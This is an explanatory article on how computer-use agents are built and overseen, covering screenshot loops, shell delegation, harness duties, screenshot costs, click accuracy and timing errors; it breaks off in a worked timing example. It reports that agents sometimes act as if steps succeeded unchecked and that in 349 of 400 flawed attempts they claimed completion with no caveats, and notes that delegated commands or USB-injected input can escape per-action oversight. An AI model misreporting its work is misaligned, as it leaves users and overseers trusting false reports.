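# Agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard: how they are built and how they are kept safe

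## What these agents are and the two ways they act

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer's software. Some agents look at pictures of the screen and, like a person, move the pointer, click and type. Others use typed commands and may never look at a window. Many products now do both. The method an agent uses affects which programs it can operate, how it fails and how easily people can monitor it.

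A bookkeeper might need to get the month's figures out of an old accounting program and into a spreadsheet, and to add the year to the start of every file name in a folder of 200 scanned invoices.

An agent that works through the screen would start with a screenshot of the accounting program's window. It would find the right report in the menus, read the figures off the image or copy them, switch to the spreadsheet, click a cell and enter them, taking a new screenshot every step or so to check the result. This is slow, but it works on a program that has no interface except its windows. The method is less suited to renaming the 200 files. If each rename takes a click, a rename key, the new name and Enter, the folder takes 800 inputs, unless the file manager has a batch-rename feature and the agent finds it.

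With a command line, the agent can handle the files easily. One line of text can tell the computer to put the year in front of the name of every file in a folder, and the computer finishes almost at once. The agent may get stuck on the accounting program. If the program can export its figures, or keeps them in a database that other software can open, a short script can fetch the rows the agent needs. If it does neither, the agent can't get the figures with a command. When GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, gave its Copilot assistant control of desktop applications, it pointed to older programs like this, which have no command line and no API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs).

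### The model, the harness and the machine

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a graphical interface as the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on a screen. A command line is an older and plainer interface, a text window in which someone types an instruction, presses Enter and reads the output. A command can search a thousand documents for a phrase, request data from a website or start another program.

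At the centre of any such agent is a model, a trained network that takes in text and images and produces text. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an engineering account of how OpenAI connects its models to a command line, explains that the model only proposes actions. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries them out and returns the results. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the same arrangement for its Claude models when they operate a screen. Claude has no direct connection to the computer, so the developer's own program receives a request such as "left click at these coordinates", performs the click, captures the result and sends it back.

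A good deal of an agent's behaviour therefore comes from the harness, as does nearly all of the control over it. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a harness also makes an agent more reliable, because it returns each result to the model in a form the model has to deal with before it continues. Without that, they warn, models tend to repeat their earlier plan as if no result had come back. Their position paper draws on the mid-twentieth-century science of control systems, so this is more an argument than a measurement, but it fits the way both OpenAI and Anthropic build their loops.

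A screenshot is an image of the screen at one moment, so the agent misses anything that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. An operating-system permission is a right that the computer's basic software grants or refuses to a program. On a Mac, a program needs the Screen Recording permission to capture the screen and the Accessibility permission to work the controls of other applications. Copilot guides its users through granting both. A command that renames files needs neither permission and normally has the same rights over files as the user's account, unless someone runs it in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and programs an agent can reach.

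### Two designs, and a mixture of them

In a direct loop, the model receives screenshots and chooses each mouse or keyboard action. In command-line control, the model issues typed commands or scripts and receives the results mostly as text. Both designs repeat the same cycle, in which the model proposes an action, the computer executes it, and the model receives the result. They differ in the actions the model can request and the results it receives.

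An agent that works through the screen can make only a few kinds of request. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's tool offers screenshots, various kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, key combinations, waiting and little else. The agent has to combine these to do anything in any application. A shell is the program that reads and runs typed commands, and the shell tool that Xu and colleagues describe accepts only one kind of request, which is to run a command, but that command can be almost anything.

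A developer can give an agent both the screen tool and the shell tool. Anthropic treats them as separate tools that can be used together, and its sample request gives Claude both, plus a text editor, and asks it to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Claude could open a browser and click its way to a picture, or it could download one with a command.

OpenAI's current developer guide offers two ways to operate an interface, and the second does not fit neatly under either definition. In the first, the model returns structured mouse and keyboard actions, which is a direct loop. In the second, the model writes a short program that moves the mouse and presses the keys. The program can contain several clicks, repeated steps or a condition ("if the window has not opened, wait"), and it can send screenshots back at the end. OpenAI recommends this second way for its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's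 earlier *Computer use* already described harnesses that mix visual and programmatic work.

The script still has to click the right spot on the screen and can still operate a program that has only windows, so it would be a stretch to call this command-line control. But the model no longer looks at the screen before every click. In its sample instructions, OpenAI tells the model to check the screen "after a short group of actions", and the model partly decides how short. The bookkeeper's script might copy ten figures before a person or the model checks whether the first one landed in the right cell.

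### What "delegated" can mean

People often say that an agent delegates work to the command line. This can mean at least three things, which differ in who picks the steps.

Sometimes the model writes shell commands itself instead of working through the screen, and the same model still makes every choice. To rename the 200 invoices, it writes a command and reads the output. If the output shows that two files would have ended up with the same name, it writes another command to resolve the conflict.

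Sometimes the model calls a skill, a packaged set of commands and instructions that lets an agent operate one application from the command line. In the OpenAI system, a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and any scripts and reference material. The model finds the folder, reads the instructions and runs the scripts. Xu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any repeated pattern of work. Skills are meant to keep agents from working out the same procedure afresh on every run, with inconsistent results. If somebody had written a skill for the old accounting program, the model could call an "export the month's figures" script, whose steps that person would have fixed in advance.

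Sometimes an outer program hands a whole job, such as copying figures and renaming files, to a terminal agent. A terminal agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, works mainly by running commands. It has its own model and harness, chooses which commands to run and in what order, and reports back when it finishes or stops without finishing.

Strictly, only this last case is delegation, which means handing a whole task or subtask to another program or agent that chooses the steps. Using the term more loosely causes confusion, because a safeguard that monitors the model's own commands covers everything the model writes but may miss all the commands a different agent writes.

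### From a 2024 beta to ordinary products

Research on agents that use a screen goes back further, but their public history starts on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a test version that let developers direct Claude to look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. Anthropic called the ability experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and admitted that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which ran on a model trained specially for graphical interfaces. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that worked in its own remote browser, which the user could take over at any point. It could not have used the bookkeeper's accounting program, which was installed on an office computer. OpenAI folded Operator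 into ChatGPT in July 2025.

Anthropic had put computer use into a general-purpose model from the start. OpenAI did so in 2026 with GPT-5.4, as Nolan (2026) reported on 5 March in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*. OpenAI called it its first general-purpose model with built-in computer use, and trained it both to write code that operates a computer and to issue mouse and keyboard commands in response to screenshots. Google added computer use for browsers, mobile apps and desktops to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation*. Computer use was also a headline feature of GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI promised businesses that the model could write code and also work through everyday applications that have no API. However, Forlini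 (2026) observed in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that having a model operate the computer was still not a mainstream part of how most people worked on one.

Some coding agents are also gaining control of the desktop. GitHub's release of 1 October 2026 added desktop control, as a public preview on macOS and Windows, to products including Copilot CLI, which people use from the command line. *Cursor peut désormais contrôler votre ordinateur* reports that the agent in the code editor Cursor, which could previously edit source code, run shell commands and automate web pages, can now click, type and take screenshots in any graphical application on the developer's machine. OpenAI has updated the practice examples in its guide to use the newer GPT-6.2 models.

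### Three questions for comparing them

Because a single product can include both routes, it is more useful to assess the safety of each route than to ask whether, say, Copilot is safer than Claude. For each route, the main questions are what the agent can observe, what it can cause, and who can inspect or stop each step.

A screenshot is useful because it shows the agent what the user would see. If the accounting program warns that the month is still open, the warning appears in the screenshot, but so does a private email in the next window. Figures further down the list don't appear until the agent scrolls. A command that reads an exported file returns every digit exactly but doesn't show the warning. Command output can also be incomplete. The OpenAI shell tool lets the model limit how much output comes back, and when a command prints more than that, the system keeps the beginning and the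 end and drops the middle. Some agents combine sources. Copilot, for example, looks at the screen and also reads the text and controls that an application exposes to accessibility software.

Wang and colleagues give a reason to consider what an agent can do separately from what it can observe. An agent needs enough internal detail to tell situations apart and enough available actions to respond to them, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit. A shell that can rename anything is little help if the agent cannot tell that the accounting program has frozen. With a mouse and keyboard, an agent can reach more or less whatever the logged-in person could reach by hand, usually making one small change at a time. A single command can change 200 files, so a mistake in the renaming pattern spoils 200 names, while a slip of the mouse would have spoiled one. This is only a tendency, since one click on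 "Send payment" can do more harm than 200 bad file names.

In a direct loop, the harness can check each click before carrying it out, because every click arrives as a separate request. In one of OpenAI's practice examples, the harness permits only screenshots and a left click on one particular control, and it rechecks the control's position just before clicking in case the page has shifted. But a click is recorded as a pair of coordinates, so nobody can judge it without the screenshot it refers to. Anyone who knows the language can read a command on its own, but the bookkeeper probably doesn't know it, and a single "yes" may approve all 200 renames. Copilot asks for permission before it controls an application, and the user can choose to always allow that application.

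Delegation makes this last question harder. The outer program has its own request and the terminal agent's final report, but the commands in between may be recorded only in the terminal agent's log. In that case, only whoever runs that agent's harness can stop a command.

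## The direct loop from screenshot to mouse and keyboard action

In a direct loop, the harness and the model take turns until the task is finished or the harness calls a halt.

### One full cycle

Suppose the task is to open the month's report in the bookkeeper's accounting program and save a copy. The harness sends the model that request in plain words, along with a notice that a screen is available. The model has no image yet, so its first reply often contains only a request for a screenshot. OpenAI tells developers to expect this. The harness captures the screen and returns the image. The model's next reply might specify a left click 210 pixels from the left edge and 40 from the top, where the Reports menu is. The harness converts this into an input event, carries it out, captures the screen again and returns the new image.

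Every request has an identifier, which the harness returns with the result. In OpenAI's format the request also arrives with the status "completed", which means only that the model has finished writing the request and that the harness still has to carry it out.

The cycle ends when a reply contains no action. That reply may hold an answer or a question for the user. In pseudocode:

```
history = [task]
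repeat up to LIMIT times:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no actions:
        check the result in the application, then stop
    for each action in reply, in order:
        if the rules forbid it, or it fails: skip the rest
        otherwise carry it out
    add the outcomes and a new screenshot to history
stop and report that the run hit its limit
```

Without the limit on rounds, an agent that keeps clicking an unresponsive button could run up charges for hours. The sample loop in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's current documentation for Claude, stops after ten rounds, and OpenAI's samples stop after six or 20. The limit can depend on budget. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which reports a safety test on a Linux desktop, allowed open-source models 20 steps per task but Claude models only 15, partly because Claude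 cost more to run. A limit can also stop the bookkeeper's agent halfway, with the report open and no copy saved. The harness should also stop early if the model's reply is cut off, and OpenAI warns developers never to execute a partly written action.

### The actions a model can request

| Purpose | OpenAI, 9 actions | Anthropic, 17 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | `screenshot` | `screenshot`, `zoom` |
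| Clicking | `click`, `double_click` | `left_click`, `right_click`, `middle_click`, `double_click`, `triple_click` |
| Moving and dragging | `move`, `drag` | `mouse_move`, `left_click_drag`, `left_mouse_down`, `left_mouse_up`, `cursor_position` |
| Scrolling | `scroll` | `scroll` |
| Keyboard | `type`, `keypress` | `type`, `key`, `hold_key` |
| Waiting | `wait` | `wait` |

The number of actions differs mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic group the same operations differently. For example, OpenAI makes the mouse button a setting of `click`, while Anthropic has a separate action for each button. A few actions also differ in function. Anthropic's `zoom` returns one region of the screen at full resolution, for small print that the model can't read in the whole picture. Anthropic's `wait` takes a number of seconds, up to 300, while OpenAI's takes no length, so the harness sets it.

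Both lists separate typing text from pressing keys, and a model can choose the wrong action. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fast these agents work, found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview at its lowest reasoning setting repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. It averaged 56 steps and 492 seconds per task, compared with 32.5 steps and 268 seconds at the medium setting.

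### One action at a time, or several

OpenAI's preview tool returned one action per request. Its current tool returns an ordered list of actions, and the August 2026 version of Claude's tool also often returns several in one reply. To save the report as a PDF, an agent might click File, then Export, then PDF. Batching these clicks reduces three model calls and three screenshots to one of each.

The harness has to run a batch in order, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. If the first action clicks a search box and the second types a name, the name goes wherever the click put the cursor. Anthropic therefore requires the harness to stop at the first failure and report every remaining action as not executed, so the model can make a new plan. If the application asks a person to approve risky steps, it has to check before each action, since one batch can contain a whole purchase.

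Stopping a batch of actions at the first failure catches only failures the harness can detect, such as a click outside the screen or a crashed input program. If a click lands on an empty part of the window, the harness reports "OK" and the typing goes ahead into the wrong place. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns of this as compounding error. It recommends batches for tasks like filling in several fields of a form, but advises against them when the agent is exploring an unfamiliar program or recovering from a mistake.

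Models can learn something like this rule in training. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a model that learned computer tasks by trial and error and began to group its actions, although the training did not aim at that. It went from about one action per reply to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its runs became 33–45% shorter with no loss in task performance. It grouped predictable sequences such as File, Export, PDF, but not actions whose outcome depended on a network response or on a dialog that it needed to look at. A model may still group actions wrongly in a program that seems predictable, such as an old accounting program that only sometimes shows an extra warning.

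### What the screenshot leaves out

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, write the agent's choice as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action:

```
π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c)
```

Here a_t is the action at step t, and g is the user's goal. The constraints c are limits such as "don't change any figures". The observation o_t is what the agent receives at that step, which in a direct loop is the screenshot. The last term, h_t, is what the agent carries forward from earlier steps.

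The computer's full state, s_t, includes everything in memory and on disk and, for many tasks, the state of a remote server. It does not appear in the formula because the agent never receives it. Engineers call this partially observed control, because the action changes s_t but the policy has to choose that action from o_t and whatever it remembers. A batch makes the problem a little harder because the model chooses all its actions from one screenshot, so from the second action onwards it relies on a prediction of the screen.

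The screenshot o_t can omit much of the desktop's state s_t. A dialog may be waiting behind the main window, or the report may have 400 rows, of which 30 are visible. The capture method can also miss things that are on the screen. Anthropic describes drop-down menus that the operating system draws outside the area a browser screenshot covers, so the model appears to be failing to use a menu that its screenshot doesn't show.

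A program may still be working when its window looks idle, as when an accounting program is writing an export file. Chen and colleagues add that windows change on their own and that permission prompts can appear after the agent has formed its plan. The agent may also take a screenshot before the program has redrawn its window.

An editor shows the same text whether or not it has been saved to disk, so a screenshot may not show whether a save worked. In one of OpenAI's practice exercises, the agent types a short note into an editor and saves it, and the harness then reads the file directly. The live version won't start if the note is already in the file, because a leftover from an earlier run would pass the check. Such checks are useful because, according to Anthropic, Claude sometimes acts as if an action succeeded without checking. Developers can tell it to take a screenshot after each step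 and state whether the step worked, but that helps only when the screen shows the result.

A command line can't show an agent everything, but it can list the folder and print the size of the saved copy. In a direct loop, the agent would have to open a file manager to check.

### What the harness has to do

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team and the Xlang Lab, describes an agent whose direct loop is about as simple as one can be. The agent has no access to a shell or to the accessibility tree (the list of controls and text that screen readers use). Even in such a system, the harness has to do a good deal of work to turn the model's output into actions on the computer.

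The harness has to capture the screen at a size the model accepts and, if it shrinks the image, convert the model's coordinates back to the screen's original scale. It also has to translate key names, since a model may write "CTRL" or "ARROWLEFT" where Playwright, a common program for controlling browsers, uses "Control" and "ArrowLeft". If the model asks for a click with Shift held down, the harness presses Shift, clicks, and releases Shift. One of OpenAI's samples releases the keys even when the click fails, because a key left down would interfere with later actions. It also releases the mouse button if a drag fails.

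These small translations go wrong in practice. Aggarwal and colleagues built a test application that records the input it receives and compares it with the input the harness was supposed to send. They found several errors in widely used tools. From the model's side, such an error looks like a key that didn't work, and someone reading the log would probably blame the model.

The harness doesn't know how long a program needs to open a menu, so it has to guess how long to wait. When the model asks for a pause, OpenAI's sample for a local desktop waits two seconds and its sample for a hosted desktop waits one. Much of the waiting is unintentional. Aggarwal and colleagues put the usual delay between an action and the next screenshot at 2–3 seconds, which gives menus time to open. When they cut that delay to 2–28 milliseconds, a screenshot could arrive before the program had reacted, and some of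 the time saved was lost to extra waits and extra turns.

The harness also has to maintain both the conversation history, which the model provider may store, and the state of the desktop, including its open windows and logged-in accounts. OpenAI points out that resuming the conversation does not restore the browser session. If the computer restarts halfway through the bookkeeper's task, the conversation history will still describe the report as open when it no longer is.

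### Where the input enters the computer

The model's request for a click is the same no matter what carries it out. A harness can deliver the click in several places, and this choice affects which programs the agent can reach and what someone has to install.

With browser automation, a program such as Playwright or Selenium passes the agent's click to a web page. This is simple to set up and works for web applications, but it can't operate a desktop accounting program and may miss menus that the operating system draws.

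A virtual display is a desktop that a computer draws in memory, with no monitor attached. On Linux, Xvfb draws the desktop and xdotool can send mouse and keyboard events. Anthropic's reference implementation is a small Linux desktop of this kind, with Firefox and the office suite LibreOffice already installed. The agent gets a whole desktop separate from the user's own, and the separation gives some protection. But the developer has to install everything the task needs, and an accounting program written for Windows may not run there.

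A remote desktop sends the picture and the input over a network, often through a protocol called VNC. The machine can be in the next room or in a data centre, and it can run Windows. The connection can also limit the input. The hosted desktop in OpenAI's example accepts only a start and an end point for each drag, so the harness has to break a curved path into straight pieces.

Operating-system calls act on the computer the harness is running on. PyAutoGUI, a Python library, sends mouse and keyboard events on Windows, Mac and Linux. An agent that has to use the bookkeeper's own machine and programs sends its input this way. The agent usually needs special permissions, and it moves the same pointer as the person. PyAutoGUI has a fail-safe that stops the script when someone pushes the pointer into a corner of the screen, and OpenAI tells developers to leave it on. Apple's iOS doesn't let outside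 developers send input this way.

*HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) operates the target computer through external hardware, so nothing has to be installed on it. The hardware is three off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $30 in total. The first captures the video signal from the target's screen. The second is a $4 microcontroller, a tiny computer that plugs into the target's USB port and presents itself as an ordinary keyboard and mouse. The third connects the microcontroller to a separate control computer, where the agent runs. "HID" stands for human interface device, the standard that keyboards and mice follow.

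Emulating a mouse is awkward because a mouse reports only how far it has moved, and each operating system scales that movement differently. HIDAgent first moves the pointer up and left far enough that it must be in the top-left corner. It then moves the pointer to two points a known distance apart, takes a screenshot at each, and compares the images to learn how far the pointer travels on that screen. It moves in only one direction during the comparison so it can ignore other changes, such as the moving hand of a clock icon. For long movements it sends many ten-pixel steps, since most systems speed up a fast-moving pointer. It also pauses for about a tenth of a second between commands, because early versions sent input faster than any person would and confused the target devices.

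Bigham connected the kit to Claude and tried it on Android, iOS, Mac and Windows. The agent could complete some steps of simple tasks, such as opening a new note, but often failed to locate items on large desktop screens. The trials were informal and had no success rates, so they show that the connection works but give little evidence of how well an agent performs over it. The iPhone needed two accessibility settings switched on, while the Mac and Windows machines only displayed a keyboard set-up window, which the user could ignore.

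The Mac's permission screens control what software may do, so they don't restrict input from a keyboard. If the agent's input arrives through a USB port, the target computer has no obvious way to distinguish it from the bookkeeper's typing, so any check on individual actions has to run on the control computer. However, anyone can stop the agent by unplugging the cable.

### What the history costs

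Models read text and images as tokens, small units that providers charge for. Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. That is modest for one image, but the model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the provider has to process the whole conversation so far, including the old screenshots still in it.

Suppose each step adds one screenshot and the harness keeps them all. The first call reads one image, the second reads two, and the nth reads n. The total is

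1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

If the model rereads every earlier screenshot at each step, a 50-step task requires 50 × 51/2 = 1,275 image readings. The 50 screenshots contain 50,000 to 90,000 tokens, but with rereading the model processes about 1.3 to 2.3 million. Doubling the task to 100 steps roughly quadruples the total, to 5,050 readings. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed two agents on 39 desktop tasks and found that model calls took most of the time, and that later calls had longer prompts and were slower. A terminal agent's history also grows with every step, but a command that renames 200 files and prints one line adds very little to it.

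Batching reduces the number of steps, and the total number of readings falls by a larger proportion. Shortening a 50-step run by 40%, about the middle of the range in *CUA-Gym*, leaves 30 steps and 465 readings, a little over a third of the original total.

Caching lowers the price of each repeated reading. The provider stores its work on the start of the conversation and reuses it as long as that start has not changed. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for the stored part. In the 50-step run, the model reads each image once at full price and does the other 1,225 readings at a tenth of that, for a total equal to about 173 full-price readings. Cached images still count toward the model's input limit. With the rest of the conversation included, a model that accepts 200,000 tokens can reach that limit in well under 100 screenshots.

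Dropping old screenshots saves space but interferes with caching. If the harness removes the oldest one at every step, the provider has to reprocess everything after that point at full price each time. Anthropic's guidance from May 2026 was to keep the latest three screenshots, let 25 more build up, and then replace the oldest 25 at once with a short line of text. *Qwen-CUA* similarly keeps at most 20 screenshots in view and drops the oldest ten together. The model's reasoning and past actions stay in the history as text.

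The following figures are for 50 steps. They leave out text and any charge for storing the cache, and apply the 10% price to every row.

| What the harness keeps | Image readings | Most images in one call | Cost with caching, in full-price readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,275 | 50 | about 173 |
| The latest 3, dropping one each step | 147 | 3 | about 144 |
| At least 3, dropping 25 at a time | 725 | 28 | about 120 |
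| Up to 20, dropping 10 at a time | 675 | 20 | about 140 |

Dropping screenshots 25 at a time makes the model process almost five times as many images as keeping only three, but it costs less because nearly all of those images come from the cache. Without caching, keeping only three is far cheaper. Anthropic also applies a stricter size limit to every image in a Claude request that contains more than 20 images, so a harness that lets 28 build up may have to shrink them all.

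The agent loses some information with each screenshot it discards, though perhaps not much. *Where and How to Prune* (2026) found that old screenshots contain a lot of redundant detail. Trimming the current one did more harm. When a small model received only half of the current image's tokens, its average score on a set of phone tasks fell from about 70% to 66%. *Qwen-CUA* reports a score of 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks, with never more than 20 images in view. But in *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), keeping two screenshots instead of four was the only saving in the study that clearly reduced accuracy. It cut the total input by about a third and the longest single input by nearly 40%. If the bookkeeper's agent discards a screenshot without writing down a figure it contains, it can't compare that figure with one it sees ten screens later.

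For Claude's newest models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic now advises against having the harness remove old screenshots, because removing one invalidates all the reasoning the model produced after it. Anthropic instead recommends smaller screenshots and, when the conversation gets too long, compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier history. In its May guidance, Anthropic says the summary should repeat the user's instructions word for word, because an agent that loses them drifts from the task.

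## Finding the right place on the screen and clicking in time

An agent's next click depends on the newest screenshot, however many old ones it keeps. The model has to turn an intention such as "press Save" into the right position or control on the screen, a step researchers call grounding. An agent can plan the bookkeeper's export perfectly and still fail because it clicks 30 pixels too low. It can also fail by choosing the right spot but clicking after the window has changed.

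### From the image to the screen

A model that works from pixels answers with coordinates in the image it received, counted from the top-left corner. That image is often smaller than the screen. OpenAI prefers full-resolution screenshots, up to 10.24 million pixels, because they make clicks more accurate. When those use too many tokens, it reports strong results at 1440×900 and 1600×900. The harness then has to convert the model's answer:

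```
x_screen = x_image × (screen width / image width)
y_screen = y_image × (screen height / image height)
```

Suppose the screen measures 2880×1800, the image measures 1440×900, and the model finds the Save button at (700, 450). The horizontal position is 700 × 2880/1440 = 1400 and the vertical position is 450 × 1800/900 = 900, so the harness clicks at (1400, 900).

If the developer forgets this step, the harness clicks at (700, 450) on the real screen, 700 pixels too far left and 450 too high. The error shrinks towards the top-left corner. A File menu at (20, 15) in the image is at (40, 30) on the screen, so the unscaled click lands 20 pixels too far left and may still open the menu. A developer who tests only that menu could conclude that the harness works.

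Horizontal and vertical coordinates need separate ratios because shrinking an image can change its proportions. For example, a 2880×1800 screen shrunk to 1600×900 needs a factor of 1.8 across and 2 down. If the model sees only a cropped part of the screen, the harness scales the point to the crop's original size and then adds the position of the crop's top-left corner.

Some set-ups use fractions instead of pixel counts. In EvalScope's *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a version of a grounding test described below, the model gives each coordinate as a number between 0 and 1. The Save button is then at about (0.486, 0.5). The harness multiplies these fractions by the screen's width and height, so it doesn't need the image size.

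### Accessibility trees and web pages

An agent can find controls by reading the accessibility tree that screen readers use, instead of by sight. The launch post *Show HN* explains that programs access this tree through the Accessibility API on macOS, UI Automation on Windows and AT-SPI on Linux.

The agent-desktop tool operates Mac applications through typed commands. Its `snapshot` command lists an application's controls and gives the interactive ones short labels such as `@e1`. The agent can then look up a control's role, text, value and position, and whether it is visible, enabled, checked or focused. If Save is labelled `@e1`, the model presses it by writing `agent-desktop click @e1`, without giving screen coordinates. This counts as command-line control, even though it presses a button in a window.

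A browser keeps a similar structure for each web page, called the document object model (DOM). It contains the page's elements, their text and attributes such as a link's address. An agent can use the DOM to find a button by its label even when the button is below the part of the page shown in the screenshot.

| What the agent reads | What it usually exposes | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
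| Screenshot | Everything visible, including pictures, layout and warnings | Anything outside the view; whether a control is enabled, unless it looks different |
| Accessibility tree | Roles, text, values, positions and states of controls | Controls without labels; anything the application paints itself |
| DOM | Elements, text, links and attributes of a web page | Other applications; content that the page paints as an image |

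Both structures are limited to what the application supplies. An old accounting program might expose a window title and nothing inside the window. Cua, which publishes open-source tools for desktop agents, has said that accessibility data is unreliable in the 3D program Blender, the design program Figma, music software and game engines, among other programs. Web pages have the same gap. Excel for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, an area that the page paints directly, so an agent can't read the spreadsheet's cells from the page's structure.

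Desktop drivers, the programs that carry out an agent's actions, therefore need a fallback. agent-desktop tries every accessibility method it has before using mouse events. Cua's driver, which runs on macOS, Windows and Linux, has an optional add-on that combines a model for detecting controls in an image with one for reading text. According to *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026), the driver also uses a private Apple interface on the Mac for applications with sparse accessibility trees. This could stop working, because Apple can change private interfaces without warning outside developers.

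A tree can also be complete but slow to read, because the tool has to go through many elements. agent-desktop saves the details of the labelled controls so that a later click doesn't require searching the whole tree. According to its documentation, this is 10 to 100 times faster than searching, but after the interface changes, a new snapshot may give `@e1` to a different button. A model that reuses a label from several steps back could therefore press the wrong thing.

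An agent that uses both the accessibility tree and screenshots, as Copilot does, can identify the Export button exactly from the tree and still see the warning that the program drew beside it.

### How often models hit the target

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a grounding test built from the everyday work of people with at least five years' experience in the software they were using. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full screenshot, from 23 applications including Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. Annotators drew a tight box around the correct control. The model scores a hit if its point falls inside the box. If it answers with a box instead of a point, the centre of that box counts as its point.

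The targets are tiny, averaging 0.07% of the screenshot's area. On a 2880×1800 screen, a square target of that size would be about 60 pixels wide, or 30 pixels if the image were shrunk to 1440×900. In the shrunken image, a model aiming at the middle could be off by only 15 pixels horizontally or vertically and still hit the target.

Much of the test's difficulty came from the size of the search area. The best model scored 18.9% when the test came out. Li and colleagues raised that to 48.1% without further training. They had a second model, GPT-4o, suggest where the control was likely to be, then cropped the image to those areas and searched again.

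Newer models have gone well past that with no such help. OpenAI reported these results in September 2026, all without tools:

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro score | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | about 1 in 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | about 1 in 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | nearly 1 in 4 |

These numbers come from a test that gives the model one attempt at a still picture, with targets smaller than most buttons people press, so they don't measure how often it would fail at office work. *MMBench GUI* (2026) describes the test as largely decoupled from any task that follows.

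On longer tasks, clicking in the right place can be almost no problem. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gave agents 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web, with only screenshots as input. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Opus 5.5 lost points on only two tasks, both of which required the agent to follow a drawn line.

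That covers only one office suite, with familiar menus. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) checked more than 2,800 intermediate goals across over 300 desktop tasks and still lists click mistakes among the critical ways models fail. The bookkeeper's accounting program may well be harder to click through than Excel, but even there, misreading a digit is at least as worrying as missing a button.

### Why small errors don't simply multiply

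A tempting calculation takes the chance of hitting the target, p, and raises it to the number of clicks, n. With Claude Fable 5's 87.3% and a task of 30 clicks, this gives

0.873³⁰ ≈ 0.017

so the agent should finish fewer than two such tasks in 100. Yet the same model completed 86.0% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified from screenshots alone, with up to 100 steps allowed for each, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Some of the discrepancy comes from the tiny targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, and some tasks need far fewer than 30 clicks. But the calculation also treats the first miss as the end of the run, and in a direct loop it usually isn't. If the agent clicks beside the Reports menu, the next screenshot shows no open menu, and the agent can click again.

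Let d be the chance that the agent notices a miss and can still put it right. Assume that each new attempt has the same chance p, and that an unnoticed miss ruins the task. The chance q that a step eventually succeeds is the chance of a hit plus the chance of a noticed miss followed by eventual success:

```
q = p + (1 − p) × d × q
q = p / (1 − (1 − p) × d)
```

With p still at 87.3%, the result for a 30-click task depends heavily on d.

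| Misses noticed and corrected | Chance of finishing 30 clicks |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 96% |

At 90%, a successful run needs only about four extra clicks, so on a long task, noticing mistakes can matter more than a few percentage points of clicking accuracy.

The formula is still too simple. Many misses land on empty space and do no harm even if nobody notices. But a second attempt isn't always an independent chance to succeed. For four of the models that Artificial Analysis tested, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. Agents also overlook their own errors. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. An agent will probably notice that a menu failed to open, but it is much less likely to notice that it read an 8 as a 3,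 because it would have to doubt its own reading to look again.

When clicks can't be undone, the chance of success is the accuracy of a single click raised to the power of the number of clicks. If a bookkeeper's agent approves five payments and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all five right is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. A later screenshot may reveal a mistake, but the money has already gone. An agent can also make an irreversible click by accident. If "Save draft" sits next to "Send", a small error in aiming at "Save draft" can send the message. Chen and colleagues similarly note that small icons and checkboxes can have consequences far out of proportion to their size.

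### When the screen changes before the click

An accurately aimed click can still go wrong, because the screen may change while the model processes the screenshot and chooses an action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this delay on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The average time from screenshot to click was 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23. The sample is small and faster models will shorten the delay, but six seconds is long enough to cause mistakes.

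In the accounting program, an unlucky step might go like this:

```
0.0 s   The harness captures the screen. "Export" is at (1400, 900).
0.1 s   The model starts work on the image.
2.0 s   A dialog opens: "Close this month?" Its "Yes" button covers (1400, 900).
6.5 s   The harness clicks at (1400, 900) and closes the month.
7.0 s   The next screenshot shows the result.
```

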